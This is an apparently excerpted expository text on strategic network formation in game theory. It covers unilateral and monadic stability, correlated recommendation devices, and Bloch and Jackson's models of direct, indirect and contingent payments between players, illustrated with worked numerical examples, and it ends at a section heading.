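A player might make a proposal without negotiating and trust the others to accept it if it does them no harm. The sociologists Arnout van de Rijt and Vincent Buskens used this idea in 2008 to define unilateral stability. One player may cut any of their own links and propose any number of new ones. Each proposed partner compares the whole resulting network with the present one and accepts unless the change would make them worse off. A Nash equilibrium is unilaterally stable if no player can gain this way.

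One trader who trusts the others can achieve the same result as a group acting together. If A proposes links to both B and C, all three would gain, so B and C accept and the empty trade network does not last. Among the three research firms, where every new link benefits both firms it connects, only the complete network is unilaterally stable.

In 2010, Robert Gilles and Sudipta Sarangi proposed a more limited kind of trust, monadic stability. Each player predicts the others' responses by looking at one link at a time. Player A expects B to agree to a new link if adding that link alone to the present network would not lower B's payoff. A expects B to cut an existing link if B would gain by doing so. Each player then makes the proposals that are best given their predictions. In a monadically stable network, these predictions must also come true.

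This kind of trust does not help the traders. A predicts that B and C would each refuse, because a single link would leave either of them with −0.01, so A proposes nothing. B and C reason in the same way, and everyone's predictions are correct. The empty trade network is therefore monadically stable, even though one proposal to both of the others would have succeeded.

Gilles and Sarangi proved that, when proposals are costly, the monadically stable networks are exactly the strictly pairwise stable ones. Strict pairwise stability has two conditions:

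- no player gains by cutting any set of their own links;
- every missing link would hurt both of its ends.

Under ordinary pairwise stability, a link can stay missing if either player objects to forming it. Monadic stability also requires the players to predict each other's actions correctly. Suppose A would gain from a link with B, but B would lose. B expects A to propose the link. But A expects B to refuse and doesn't propose, because proposing has a cost, so B's prediction is wrong.

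This can leave no monadically stable network. In Calvó-Armengol and İlkılıç's three-player example, players 2 and 3 get 1 each if they link only with each other, and player 1 gains from every link but harms the partner. Suppose each proposal has a small cost. The network with only the link between players 2 and 3 fails because player 2 expects a proposal from player 1 that never comes. The empty network fails because players 2 and 3 would link, and every other network fails because someone would cut a link with player 1. The network with only the link between players 2 and 3 is still unilaterally stable, because that test doesn't require anyone to predict proposals that fail.

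A monadically stable network exists if the game has a potential. A potential assigns each possible outcome a score, which rises whenever a player gains by changing their own choices and falls whenever the player loses by doing so. The two players on a link then always agree on whether it is worth having, because adding it would raise or lower the same score for both, so neither wants a link that the other would refuse. *The Strength of Local Structures in Decentralized Network Formation* (Betancourt, 2025) gives a condition for a stronger kind of potential, which also matches the size of each gain. For one-way links that need no consent, this potential exists exactly when every player who contributes a link to a pattern of links values that pattern equally.

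The three traders have a potential of the first kind. A score of 0 for the empty network, −1 for one link, 1 for two links and −2 for three links moves in the same direction as a trader's payoff whenever that trader changes their own links. The network with two links is monadically stable, as expected from the theorem, but so is the empty network. A potential guarantees that some network is monadically stable, but that network may not be a good one.

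Neither kind of trust leads the players in the five-player example to form links. A player who makes proposals from the empty network can only become the centre of a star, and loses 0.1 for every accepted proposal. Nobody would want to do this, so the empty network is unilaterally stable. The circle would benefit everyone, but no single player can propose it because it includes links between other players. The empty network is also monadically stable, since any single link would hurt both players it connects. No other network is stable in either sense, because someone would cut a link.

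The examples do not support Gilles's claim that useful networks emerge only when players are less than fully rational and make a "leap of faith". Two firms that avoid weakly dominated strategies will link without any leap of faith when proposals are free. The traders stay in the empty network when they consider only one link at a time, but escape it when they think through a whole proposal. In the five-player example, the centre of a star has no doubt that the leaves want to keep their links, but it loses by keeping its own.

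### Recommendations from outside the game

A traffic light coordinates drivers who have never met and have no reason to trust one another. The economist Robert Aumann generalised this idea in 1974 as the correlated equilibrium. An outside device picks a combination of choices at random, using probabilities the players know in advance, and sends each player a private instruction. No player can gain by disobeying their instruction if the others follow theirs.

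Gilles illustrates this with two drivers at a crossing. If one stops and the other goes, the one who stops gets 2 and the other gets 7. If both stop, they get 5 each, and if both go, they crash and get 0. A light that shows red to one driver and green to the other, with equal chances, gives each an average of 4.5. Both drivers obey the light, because going on red leads to a crash and stopping on green yields 5 instead of 7.

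Gilles also suggests a light that shows red to both drivers half the time, which would raise the average to 4.75, but drivers would not obey it. A driver who sees red knows that the other driver also sees red with probability 2/3, so stopping yields 4 on average and going yields 4.67. Gilles compares 4.67 with the 4.75 a driver expects before seeing the light, but the driver decides after seeing it. Drivers will stop on red only if the light shows red to both at most one third of the time.

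The same problem affects Gilles's example of a recommender for networks, which has the following payoffs:

| Links | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1–2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1–3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2–3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1–2 and 1–3 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| 1–2 and 2–3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1–3 and 2–3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| All three | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The best Nash equilibrium gives each player 3. Gilles's device recommends the links 1–2 and 1–3 with probability 1/12, the links 1–3 and 2–3 with probability 2/3, and the complete network with probability 1/4. If everyone followed these recommendations, the players would get about 3.67, 3.17 and 3.08 on average, so all three would do better than in the best equilibrium.

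When told to name both of the others, however, player 2 knows that the device has chosen the complete network, and can get 8 instead of 2 by leaving out player 3. Player 3 has a similar reason to disobey. When told to name only player 1, player 3 knows that obeying would lead to the links 1–2 and 1–3 and a payoff of 1, and can get 2 by naming nobody.

Gilles checks whether player 2 would gain by always naming only player 1, whatever the device recommends. That would yield 2.67 on average, less than the 3.17 from following the device. But this tests only whether a player would choose to ignore the device before hearing its recommendation. Game theorists call an arrangement that passes this weaker test a coarse correlated equilibrium. Gilles's arrangement would work if players had to commit to obeying in advance, but it fails if they can decide after hearing the recommendation.

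A public lottery over Nash equilibria avoids this difficulty. If the five players face a link cost of 0.4 instead of 0.6, the star is both efficient and a Nash equilibrium. But its centre gets 0.4 while each leaf gets 0.85, so the players may disagree about who should take the centre.

A public draw can decide who becomes the centre. The player drawn proposes to everyone, and everyone else proposes only to that player. After the draw, the centre would lose 0.1 by leaving out a leaf, and a leaf's payoff would fall to 0 if it left out the centre, so everyone obeys. Before the draw, each player's expected payoff is (0.4 + 4 × 0.85) / 5 = 0.76, which is more than the 0.7 each would get in a circle.

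A public lottery can only select among existing equilibria. At the original cost of 0.6, the empty network is the only one that a Nash equilibrium supports, so a public lottery can produce only that network. Private recommendations can do more, because they can keep the centre from knowing its role. Suppose that a device secretly picks one player as the centre and another as a decoy, with equal chances for everyone. It tells both to propose to all the others, and tells the remaining three to propose only to the centre. The decoy's proposals to those three go unanswered, so the result is a star.

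A player told to propose to everyone is equally likely to be the centre, with a payoff of −0.4, or the decoy, with a leaf's payoff of 0.65, so obeying yields 0.125 on average. Leaving out one of the four proposals would save the player 0.1 as the centre. As the decoy, however, the player would have a one in four chance of omitting the real centre and losing the 0.65. The average payoff would fall to about 0.094, and it would fall further with each additional omission. The other three players get 0.65 by obeying and would do worse if they dropped the centre or also linked to the decoy. Everyone therefore obeys, and before the device makes its choice, each player can expect 0.44, a fifth of the star's total value.

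Gilles leaves open whether some class of devices could guide players to highly productive networks. In this example one device can, but only under narrow conditions. The centre and the decoy must not compare their instructions. Unanswered proposals must cost no more than about 0.083 each, because the decoy makes three of them. The players must also be unable to revise their choices after they see the network, because otherwise the centre will start cutting links and the star will not last.

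## Payments between the two ends of a link

In the five-player star, the leaves gain more than enough to pay the centre to keep its links. Such payments are common. Airlines that agree to sell seats on each other's flights also agree how to split the revenue, and parties that form an electoral pact divide seats and cabinet posts. In *The Formation of Networks with Transfers among Players*, Bloch and Jackson (2004) worked out which networks such bargains can sustain. Their simplest model allows only direct transfers, which are payments between the two players joined by a link.

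### Offers and demands

The direct transfer game has three steps:

1. Every player i names an amount tᵢⱼ for each other player j. A positive amount is an offer to pay for the link, and a negative amount is a demand to receive payment for it.
2. The link between i and j forms if tᵢⱼ + tⱼᵢ ≥ 0, which means that any demand is covered by an offer.
3. Each player receives the payoff from the resulting network, minus the amounts that the player named on the links that formed.

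For the two firms, sharing research adds 3 to A's profit and takes 1 from B's. Without payments, B refuses. If A offers 2 and B demands 2, the link forms and each firm gains 1. Any payment between 1 and 3 would leave both better off. If A offered 2.5 while B demanded only 2, A would pay 2.5, B would receive 2, and 0.5 would be lost. A would do better to offer less, so in equilibrium the offer equals the demand.

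Links still need consent, because a player can block or cut any link by demanding more than the other end offers.

### Why two players must be able to bargain together

The game has the same coordination problem as Myerson's. Suppose two firms would each gain 1 from a link, but each demands 2 for it. The link does not form, and a firm acting alone could form it only by paying the other 2 for a link worth 1. The empty network is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and in this game that is true for any payoffs.

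In Myerson's game with free proposals, ruling out weakly dominated strategies was enough to make two such firms link, but it is not enough here because demanding 2 is sometimes the better choice. If the other firm happened to offer 2, a firm that demanded 2 would get 3 in total, while a firm that demanded nothing would get only 1. Bloch and Jackson note that this equilibrium is also trembling-hand perfect. Repeatedly deleting dominated strategies could remove it, but that is cumbersome when players can name any amount.

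They prefer a simpler assumption, that two players considering a link can talk about it. A pairwise equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which no unlinked pair could change the amounts they name for their own link so that one of them gains and the other does not lose. The extra condition covers only new links because a player can cut a link alone. Demands of 2 each by the two firms are not a pairwise equilibrium, because the firms could both drop their demands to zero, form the link and gain 1 each.

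### Paying the centre of a star

In the five-player example, suppose each leaf pays the centre an amount p for their link. The centre loses 0.10 on each link before payment, so it keeps the link if p is at least 0.10. A leaf gets 0.65 before payment and would get 0 without its only link, so it will pay up to 0.65. Any payment between these limits supports the star.

| Payment per link | Each leaf | Centre | Sum |
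|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.55 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 2.2 |
| 0.65 | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The star is also a pairwise equilibrium. If two leaves linked directly, each would pay 0.6 to raise the value of their contact from 0.25 to 0.5. Together they would lose 0.7, and no payment between them could make up for that.

This star lasts even when the centre can see the whole network and revise its choices, unlike the star that secret recommendations produced. But the game does not determine how the players divide the gains. Bloch and Jackson support a star with the highest possible payments, so the leaves keep nothing.

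### Supporting a good network and excluding a bad one

The empty network is still a pairwise equilibrium in this example. If one player paid the other p to form the first link, their payoffs would be −0.1 − p and −0.1 + p, which sum to −0.2 for any p. A payment can shift this loss between them but not remove it, so no two players would agree to form the first link.

A game supports a network if the network arises in at least one equilibrium, and excludes it if it arises in none. Direct payments support the star here, but they do not exclude the empty network, so players who start without links may stay without them.

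Direct payments also support some networks that are better than nothing but worse than the star. The possible networks can be narrowed down as follows:

- No network with a closed loop works, because both ends of any link in the loop would gain by cutting it.
- No separate pair works, because its two members lose 0.2 between them.
- No player can be left out of a larger group. A newcomer who links to a member of the group gains at least 0.5 + 0.25 − 0.6 = 0.15 and the member loses 0.1, so they gain at least 0.05 together.

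This leaves only the empty network and the networks that connect all five players with four links. The connected networks come in three shapes, and suitable payments support every one of them.

| Pairwise equilibrium | Sum of payoffs |
|---|---|
| Star | 2.2 |
| Line of four, with the fifth player linked to one of the two middle players | 1.7 |
| Line of five | 1.325 |
| Empty network | 0 |

In the line of five, for example, each end player pays its neighbour between 0.10 and 0.3375, and the other two links need no payment. Without payments, only the empty network was stable. With payments, the empty network is still stable, but so are three better ones.

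The only obstacle is the first link, which causes a loss for the pair that forms it. Once that link exists, adding a third player would bring a joint gain of 0.05. A player who expected to join later might be willing to cover the first pair's loss, but the direct transfer game does not let players pay for links they are not part of.

Direct payments rule out the empty network when some link would help one end more than it would hurt the other. This is true of the firms with payoffs of 3 and −1, and of the outsider who would save 171 from a shorter link while its new partner only broke even. Payments do not help the three traders or the players in the connections model, because the two ends of a first link gain or lose the same amount.

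Bloch and Jackson identify one class of games in which direct payments exclude every inefficient network. In these games, players care only about their own links, and each link is worth a fixed amount to them whatever other links exist. The two players at the ends of a link can then judge it separately from the rest. If they jointly gain from it, they agree on a payment and form it. If they jointly lose, no payment can satisfy both, and one of them cuts it. The pairwise equilibria are therefore exactly the efficient networks. These conditions are very strong, and the five-player example violates them because the value of a link there depends on which other players it leads to.

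A different way to exclude bad networks is to let players bargain in turn. Currarini and Morelli and, separately, Mutuswami and Winter designed games in which each player in sequence announces the links they want and the total payoff they demand. The largest network whose value covers the demands then forms. Under some conditions, including that separate groups do not affect one another, all equilibria are efficient. Bloch and Jackson object that these results depend on the fixed order of moves and on the bargaining ending after the last move. Players who saw the outcome might want to bargain again. These games also do not specify who pays whom.

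Allowing whole groups to change links and payments together would also exclude inefficient networks. The five players could agree on a star with payments of 0.21, which no smaller group would want to leave. But this requires extensive communication among all the players, so Bloch and Jackson limit joint changes to pairs.

### The balance condition

To support a network, payments must give every player a reason to keep every link. This is hard because players can cut several links at once, and a payment that prevents one kind of cut may encourage another. Bloch and Jackson found an exact test for whether suitable payments exist.

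Let L be a set of links that player i has in network g. The player's loss from cutting them, before payments, is

mᵢ(L) = uᵢ(g) − uᵢ(g without L)

which is negative if the player would gain. Player i keeps the links in L only if i's net payments on them are no more than mᵢ(L). This must hold for every player and every set of that player's links. On each link, whatever one end pays the other receives.

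The test gives a weight wᵢ(L), which is zero or more, to each player and each set of that player's links. The weights are balanced if, for every link between i and j, the weights on i's sets containing that link add up to the same total as the weights on j's sets containing it. A network meets the balance condition if

Σᵢ Σ_L wᵢ(L) · mᵢ(L) ≥ 0

for every balanced choice of weights. The direct transfer game supports a network exactly when it meets this condition.

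If suitable payments exist, they meet each requirement that i's payments on L are at most mᵢ(L). Multiplying each requirement by the weight wᵢ(L) and adding the results cancels all the payments, because each one appears once as a cost to one end and once as income to the other, with the same total weight. The weighted sum of losses is therefore at least zero. For the converse, Bloch and Jackson use the duality theorem of linear programming to show that suitable payments must exist if no balanced weights give a negative sum.

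The simplest balanced weights put 1 on a single link for each of its two ends and 0 on everything else. With these weights, the condition requires the two ends to gain jointly from their link. The circle of five fails because each end would gain 0.0375 by cutting the link, so their joint gain from keeping it is −0.075. In the star, the centre loses 0.1 on each link however many others it keeps, so checking the links one at a time is enough. The star passes because the other end of each link gains 0.65, which leaves a joint gain of 0.55.

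### Two efficient networks that direct payments cannot support

Bloch and Jackson give two examples in which the balance condition fails for the efficient network. In one, three players form a line with links 1–2 and 2–3. Player 1 then gets 2, player 2 gets 0 and player 3 gets −1. Every other network gives everyone 0, so the line is efficient, with a total payoff of 1.

Player 3 will stay only if player 2 pays it at least 1, but player 2 gets nothing from the network itself. Player 1 could pay player 2 for the link 1–2 in the hope that player 2 would pass some of the money on to player 3. But that payment depends only on the link 1–2, so player 2 can drop player 3, keep the money and save at least 1. The balance condition gives the same result, since a weight of 1 on the link 2–3 for each of its ends makes the sum 0 − 1 = −1. Player 1 benefits from the link 2–3 but is not one of its ends,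 so payments between the ends cannot take that benefit into account.

The other example has no externalities at all. What each player gets depends only on how many links that player has:

| Own links | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Two | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The complete network is the only efficient one, with a total payoff of 1. Player 1 would gain 1 by cutting either link, so must receive at least 1 on each. Players 2 and 3 would together have to pay at least 2, but they get nothing from the network. Whatever they pay each other, at least one of them is left with a negative payoff, and that player can cut both links and get 0.

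Payments between the two ends of a link cannot support the complete network, because players 2 and 3 can each cut both of their links and lose nothing. If each could cut only the link to player 1, each would lose 2 by doing so, and would therefore pay the 1 that player 1 wants. To show that the payments fail, put a weight of 1 on each of player 1's links separately, 1 on player 2's two links together and 1 on player 3's two links together. These weights are balanced, because every link has a total weight of 1 at both ends, and they give −1 − 1 + 0 + 0 = −2.

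### When direct payments are enough

Each example suggests a condition. To avoid the problem in the line, no player should benefit from links between others. To avoid the problem in the triangle, cutting several links together should cost a player at least as much as the separate losses from cutting each one alone:

mᵢ(L) ≥ the sum of mᵢ(ij) over the links ij in L

Bloch and Jackson call payoffs convex in own links when each additional link is worth less to a player than the one before. They proved that if payoffs have this property and outsiders do not benefit from a link, the direct transfer game supports every efficient network. No link in an efficient network lowers the total payoff. Since outsiders do not gain from a link, its two ends together do not lose from it, and some payment between them makes both willing to keep it. Convexity then ensures that a player who does not want to cut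 any single link does not want to cut several either.

The three research firms narrowly fail the convexity condition because a firm's second link is worth more than its first. In the complete network, a firm loses 2.25 by cutting one link and 4 by cutting both, which is less than 2 × 2.25 = 4.5. But Calvó-Armengol pointed out that it is enough for the loss from cutting several links to be at least some fixed positive fraction of the sum of the separate losses. The firms meet this weaker condition with a fraction of 8/9. They don't need payments anyway, since every link benefits both firms it connects.

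If links harm outsiders, the theorem guarantees a Nash equilibrium but not a pairwise one. For example, the four co-authors are in a Nash equilibrium when they work in two separate pairs, but two researchers from different pairs would gain by starting a joint project. Their original partners would lose more than those two gain and would be willing to pay to prevent it, but direct payments apply only to links that form. If links neither harm nor benefit outsiders, convexity in own links is enough for a pairwise equilibrium.

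This theorem does not cover the connections model, because that model has positive externalities. Bloch and Jackson proved separately that in every game with distance-based payoffs, some efficient network is a pairwise equilibrium. In these games, the value of a contact never rises with distance, and each link costs both ends the same amount.

When the efficient network is a star, this works because the benefits between leaves run both ways. A leaf's link gives each of the other leaves a contact worth δ², which they do not pay for, but it also gives the leaf a contact worth δ² with each of them. The leaf therefore has a reason of its own to pay the centre. Together, the leaf and the centre gain

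2δ + (n − 2)δ² − 2c

from their link. Multiplying this by the n − 1 links gives the value of the whole star, so the two ends of every link gain jointly whenever the star is worth more than nothing. With five players and δ = 0.5, the centre keeps its links without payment only if c is at most 0.5. With payments, the star can survive up to a cost of 0.875, although the range of possible payments shrinks from 0.10–0.65 at c = 0.6 to 0.30–0.45 at c = 0.8. At the limit, only a payment of exactly 0.375 works.

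Payments have a similar effect in the model of the internet in *Strategic Formation of Heterogeneous Networks* (Meirom, Mannor and Orda, 2016). The players are the separately run networks that make up the internet, some of them major, such as large service providers, and the rest minor. Every player wants short routes to all the others, but cares more about routes to major players. Suppose a link costs each end 2, and being one step closer to another player is worth 5 if that player is major and 1 if it is minor. If a major and a minor player replace a two-step route with a direct link, the minor player gains 5 − 2 = 3 and the major player gets 1 − 2 = −1, so the major player refuses the link unless the minor player pays it at least 1.

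Meirom and colleagues proved that in their model, the network with the lowest total cost is always stable if players can pay each other for links, but not always if they can't. Payments also reduce the price of anarchy, which is the total cost of the worst stable network divided by the lowest possible total cost. When there are many major players and far more minor ones, the price of anarchy without payments grows in proportion to the cost of a link. With payments and enough major players, it is 3/2. As the number of major players rises, a single link to one of them brings a minor player closer to all the others, so the minor player can afford to pay more for it.

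Payments make little difference between players in the same position. In Meirom, Mannor and Orda's *Formation Games of Reliable Networks* (2014), where links often fail and players need backup routes, the major players all link to one another only if a link costs less than half the value of shortening a route to a major player by one step. Payments don't change that limit, because two major players gain or lose equally from a link between them. The two ends of the first link in the five-player example also gain or lose equally, but the internet model avoids the resulting problem by making it prohibitively costly to be cut off, so the empty network is never stable in that model, with or without payments.

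### A test that looks at one link at a time

Finding payments for a whole network can be laborious, so economists often use a simpler test. A network g is pairwise stable with transfers if it meets two conditions:

- for every link ij in g, uᵢ(g) + uⱼ(g) ≥ uᵢ(g − ij) + uⱼ(g − ij);
- for every missing link ij, uᵢ(g) + uⱼ(g) ≥ uᵢ(g + ij) + uⱼ(g + ij).

Here g − ij is the network without the link and g + ij is the network with it. Under these conditions, the two ends of every existing link jointly gain from it or break even, and no unlinked pair would jointly gain from a new link. The 2004 working paper misprints g + ij as g − ij in the second condition. Removing a link that is already missing changes nothing, so the printed condition would hold for every network.

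Bloch and Jackson proved that a network is a pairwise equilibrium exactly when it passes this test and the direct transfer game supports it. The two requirements differ because the test does not cover players cutting several links at once. In the example without externalities, the complete network passes the test, but no payments can support it. It passes because players 1 and 2 jointly gain −1 + 2 = 1 from their link, as do players 1 and 3, and players 2 and 3 jointly gain 4 from theirs.

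The test is popular in statistical work on real networks. *A model of inter-organizational network formation* (2021) describes it as one of the most common equilibrium notions in the economics of networks. One advantage is that payments cancel when the two ends' payoffs are added, so the condition for a link to form does not include them. *Testing for Externalities in Network Formation Using Simulation* (2019) takes the definition of the test from Bloch and Jackson's *Definitions of equilibrium in network formation games* (2006) and uses it to study whether people's links depend on the links of others. If they do, several networks will typically pass the test for the same payoffs, as the star, the lines and the empty network do in the five-player example.

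### When payments make matters worse

Two players who can pay each other will form any link that benefits them jointly, even if it does more harm to somebody else. Bloch and Jackson describe three players with these payoffs:

| Links | Payoffs | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 each | 0 |
| One | 1 for each linked player, 0 for the other | 2 |
| Two | 5 for the middle player, −3 for each end player | −1 |
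| Three | −2 each | −6 |

Without payments, a single link between A and B is both efficient and pairwise stable. B would also like to link with C, but C refuses because its payoff would fall from 0 to −3. With payments, B can offer C 3.5 to form the link. B then gets 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 instead of 1, and C gets −3 + 3.5 = 0.5 instead of 0. A's payoff falls from 1 to −3, and the total payoff falls from 2 to −1.

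The new network does not last either. Any network with two or three links has a negative total payoff, so whatever the payments, at least one player has a negative payoff and would do better by cutting all their links. In the empty network, any two players gain by linking. This game therefore has no pairwise equilibrium, although it had a stable and efficient network without payments.

Payments can also cause waste by making a central position too profitable. Jackson and Wolinsky show this in the connections model with three players, where they assume that the two ends of every link bargain until both gain equally from it. Take δ = 0.5 and c = 0.3. A single link gives each end 0.2. In the line 1–2–3, which is efficient, player 2 must gain as much from the link with player 3 as player 3 does. Player 3 would have 0 without it, while player 2 would still have 0.2 from the link with player 1.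 Player 2 therefore ends up with 0.2 more than player 3, and by symmetry 0.2 more than player 1. Since the line is worth 1.3 in total, the payoffs are:

| Network | Players 1 and 3 | Player 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line without payments | 0.45 each | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Line with equal bargaining | 0.367 each | 0.567 | 1.3 |
| Triangle | 0.4 each | 0.4 | 1.2 |

Each end player pays the centre δ²/3, or about 0.083. Without payments, players 1 and 3 would not link directly, because each would fall from 0.45 to 0.4. With payments, each rises from 0.367 to 0.4 by linking, because the 0.083 they stop paying the centre exceeds the 0.05 they lose on the link itself. They therefore add the third link, which lowers the group's total payoff by 0.1. With payments and δ = 0.5, the only stable network is the triangle when c is between 0.25 and 0.333, and the line when c is between 0.333 and 0.5.

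This waste depends on renegotiation. In the direct transfer game, players 1 and 3 would still owe the centre the agreed amounts after linking with each other. Each would lose 0.05 by linking, so the line would remain. High link costs also prevent the waste. In the five-player example, equal bargaining would set the payment at 0.25 per leaf. Two leaves who linked directly would each lose about 0.27, even after the payments adjusted, so the star would remain.

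An employer may want the extra link for a similar reason. Jackson and Wolinsky consider a firm whose three workers produce the value of the network, and which bargains with each worker over half of what it would lose if that worker quit. At c = 0.3, the line produces 1.3, but the firm depends heavily on the worker at the centre, who earns 0.392, leaving the firm a profit of 0.392. The triangle produces only 1.2, but each worker earns 0.267 and the firm keeps 0.4. The firm therefore prefers the triangle, giving up 0.1 of output for about 0.008 of extra profit.

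## Payments by third parties and payments that depend on the whole network

Direct payments cannot support the line 1–2–3 with payoffs of 2, 0 and −1, because player 1 benefits from the link 2–3 but cannot pay for it. Bloch and Jackson therefore also analyse games in which players can pay for other people's links, make payments depend on the whole network, or pay others not to link. A government or foundation outside the game may also pay for links. In the five-player example, a small subsidy is enough to start a network.

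### Paying for links between others

In the indirect transfer game, every player names an amount for every possible link, including links between other players. Players can offer or demand money on their own links but can only offer it on links between others, because nobody can block a link between two other players. A link forms if the amounts named for it add up to at least zero, and all players then pay what they offered.

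In the line, player 1 can now offer 1 for the link 2–3, and player 3 can demand 1. Player 1 ends up with 1 and the others with 0. If player 1 withdrew the offer, the link 2–3 would not form and player 1 would get 0, because only the full line is worth anything.

Indirect payments can also turn the line into a circle in the five-player example. The two players at the ends of the line would each lose 0.0375 by linking to each other, but their neighbours would each gain 0.125 from the shorter routes and could pay them to link. Similar payments can keep the circle in place. For each link, the two linked players receive 0.05 each, and their other neighbours pay 0.05 each. Every player then pays as much as they receive and gets 0.3. A player who cut a link would gain 0.0375 but lose 0.05 in payments. The circle is worth 1.5 in total, more than the line's 1.325 but less than the star's 2.2.

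These payments do not help the players form a first link. That link would connect only two players, so the other three would have no reason to pay for it. Even if all five bargained over it together, it would cost them 0.2 in total.

Third-party payments also create a new temptation, because a player can withdraw a subsidy and cut a link at the same time. Bloch and Jackson illustrate this with three players:

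| Links | Payoffs | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 each | 0 |
| One | 1.1 for each linked player, 0 for the other | 2.2 |
| Two | 0.1 for the middle player, 1.2 for each end player | 2.5 |
| Three | 1 each | 3 |

In the complete network, any two players could each gain 0.2 by cutting the link between them. The third player would lose 0.9 and is therefore willing to pay them 0.2 each to keep it. If all three players do this, the payments cancel and everyone gets 1. But player 1 can do better by no longer paying for the link 2–3 and cutting the link with player 2. Only the link 1–3 is then left. Player 1 gets 1.1 from it, plus the 0.2 that player 2 still pays, for a total of 1.3. No other set of payments would make the complete network an equilibrium either.

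Bloch and Jackson rule out such cases by extending the convexity condition from a player's own links to all links, so that it also covers losses from links between other players. Indirect payments then support every efficient network. If, in addition, links never harm outsiders, every efficient network is a pairwise equilibrium.

Indirect payments rule out inefficient networks only under much stronger assumptions. The value of a link to each player must not depend on which other links exist, no link may harm an outsider, and all the players must be able to bargain together over any single missing link. The players then form every link with a positive total value and no link with a negative one.

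### Payments that depend on the whole network

Indirect payments do not help the three players whose payoffs depend only on how many links they have. Player 1 can still raise its payoff from 1 to 2 by cutting a link in the complete network, and the other two still have no gains to pay from.

Contingent payments solve this problem. In the contingent game, each player names a separate list of amounts for every network that could form. The game goes through the networks in a fixed order and selects the first one that matches exactly what the lists named for it would produce. If no network matches, no links form.

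The three players can use these lists to agree that either all their links form or none do. If player 1 cuts a link, the other two links disappear, and player 1 gets 0 instead of 2. Player 1 therefore keeps both links for a payoff of 1, and no money changes hands.

Contingent payments can also replace indirect ones. In the line 1–2–3, player 1 can promise player 2 a payment of 1 if both links form, and player 2 can pass the money on to player 3. Player 2 can no longer take the money and drop the link to player 3, because the payment is due only if that link exists.

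Bloch and Jackson proved that contingent direct payments support any network in which every connected group has a total payoff of at least zero. Each group can divide its total in any way that leaves no member below zero, but direct payments cannot move money between separate groups. Suppose a link between A and B costs them 1 in total and brings a benefit of 3 to C and D, who are linked only to each other. C and D cannot subsidize the link with direct payments, but they can with contingent indirect payments, which support every efficient network in which players without links get zero.

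The proof constructs a contract for the network that the players want, called the target. In their lists, the players name the agreed payments for the target and demand impossibly large sums for every other network. A player who breaks the agreement therefore ends up either with no links or with a bill larger than any possible gain. Since nobody gets less than zero in the target, nobody wants to break the agreement.

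### Paying players not to link

Contingent indirect payments can make an efficient network a Nash equilibrium even when links harm outsiders. They may still fail to make it a pairwise equilibrium, because two unlinked players can agree to form a harmful link. Bloch and Jackson show this with four players:

- if one pair links, those two players get 3 each and the other two get 0;
- if two separate pairs link, all four players get 1;
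- in every other network, all four players get 0.

The efficient network has one link and a total payoff of 6. But if players 1 and 2 are linked, players 3 and 4 can each raise their payoff from 0 to 1 by linking as well. This lowers the total to 4. Players 1 and 2 lose 2 each, so they would like to pay players 3 and 4 not to link.

In another version of the game, players also name amounts that apply if a link does not form. Two players who could link can declare that they will do so unless others pay them enough not to. Players 3 and 4 need at least 1 each to stay unlinked, since either can get 1 by refusing the money. Players 1 and 2 can afford to pay up to 2 each.

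| What happens | Players 1 and 2 | Players 3 and 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pairs link | 1 each | 1 each | 4 |
| Players 1 and 2 pay 1 each | 2 each | 1 each | 6 |
| Players 1 and 2 pay 1.5 each | 1.5 each | 1.5 each | 6 |
| Players 1 and 2 pay 2 each | 1 each | 2 each | 6 |

Bloch and Jackson's own solution pays players 3 and 4 only 0.5 each, which is too little if players 1 and 2 stay linked whatever players 3 and 4 do. It would be enough under a contract that dissolved every link after a breach, because players 3 and 4 would then get 0 by linking. But carrying out that threat would require players 1 and 2 to give up their own link, which would still be worth 1 to each of them.

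Paying players not to link could also help the four co-authors who work in two pairs. A joint project between the pairs would raise its two authors' payoffs by 0.25 each and lower their original partners' payoffs by 1 each, so the original partners could prevent it by each paying between 0.25 and 1.

### How much the strongest result proves

If players can make contingent payments both for and against any link, any efficient network is a pairwise equilibrium. Bloch and Jackson proved that this remains true even if any group of players can jointly change the payments they name for a single link. The result also covers the three-player game in which direct payments led to a harmful second link and left no pairwise equilibrium. With contingent payments, the players can keep the single link and divide its value of 2 equally, so each gets 2/3, including the unlinked player.

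But the proof hardly uses efficiency. With three or more players, the same construction works for any network whose total payoff is at least zero. In the four-player game, it supports two separate pairs as well as a single pair. In the five-player example, it supports the star, but also a line of three players worth 0.1, with the other two left out and all five players receiving 0.02 each.

The empty network also remains an equilibrium. If everyone makes impossible demands for every network, no player can form a link alone on acceptable terms. In the five-player example, the empty network remains stable even when players can jointly change a single link, because the first link still produces a loss of 0.2. All five players could leave the empty network by rewriting the whole contract together, but payments were meant to replace that kind of group agreement.

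Someone also has to enforce these contracts. Two players can see whether their own link exists, so a direct payment is fairly easy to check. A contingent payment may depend on links between strangers, who may have reason to hide them. Payments not to link require someone to confirm that a relationship does not exist.

The threat to dissolve all links is harder still to enforce. Suppose the five players agree on a star under such a contract and the centre drops one leaf. The contract then requires the other three leaves to lose their links as well. But the four remaining players could keep a star worth 0.9, so they would all prefer to cancel the contract. The threat works only if an outside authority can stop them from renegotiating.

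A further difficulty is the number of possible networks, which is 2 to the power n(n − 1)/2, or 1,024 for five players and about 35 trillion for ten. In the contingent indirect game, each of five players names ten amounts for each of the 1,023 networks with links. A real contract can be much shorter, because the proof needs only two clauses, one for the target and one for everything else. The line 1–2–3 needs only a promise that depends on one other link. But to find a good target, the players must still know how much different networks are worth to everyone. *Implementation of welfare maximizing networks* (Hougaard and Tvede, 2025) shows that a planner who lacks this information can still reach a network with the highest total value if the players have it.

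### Pledges in small steps

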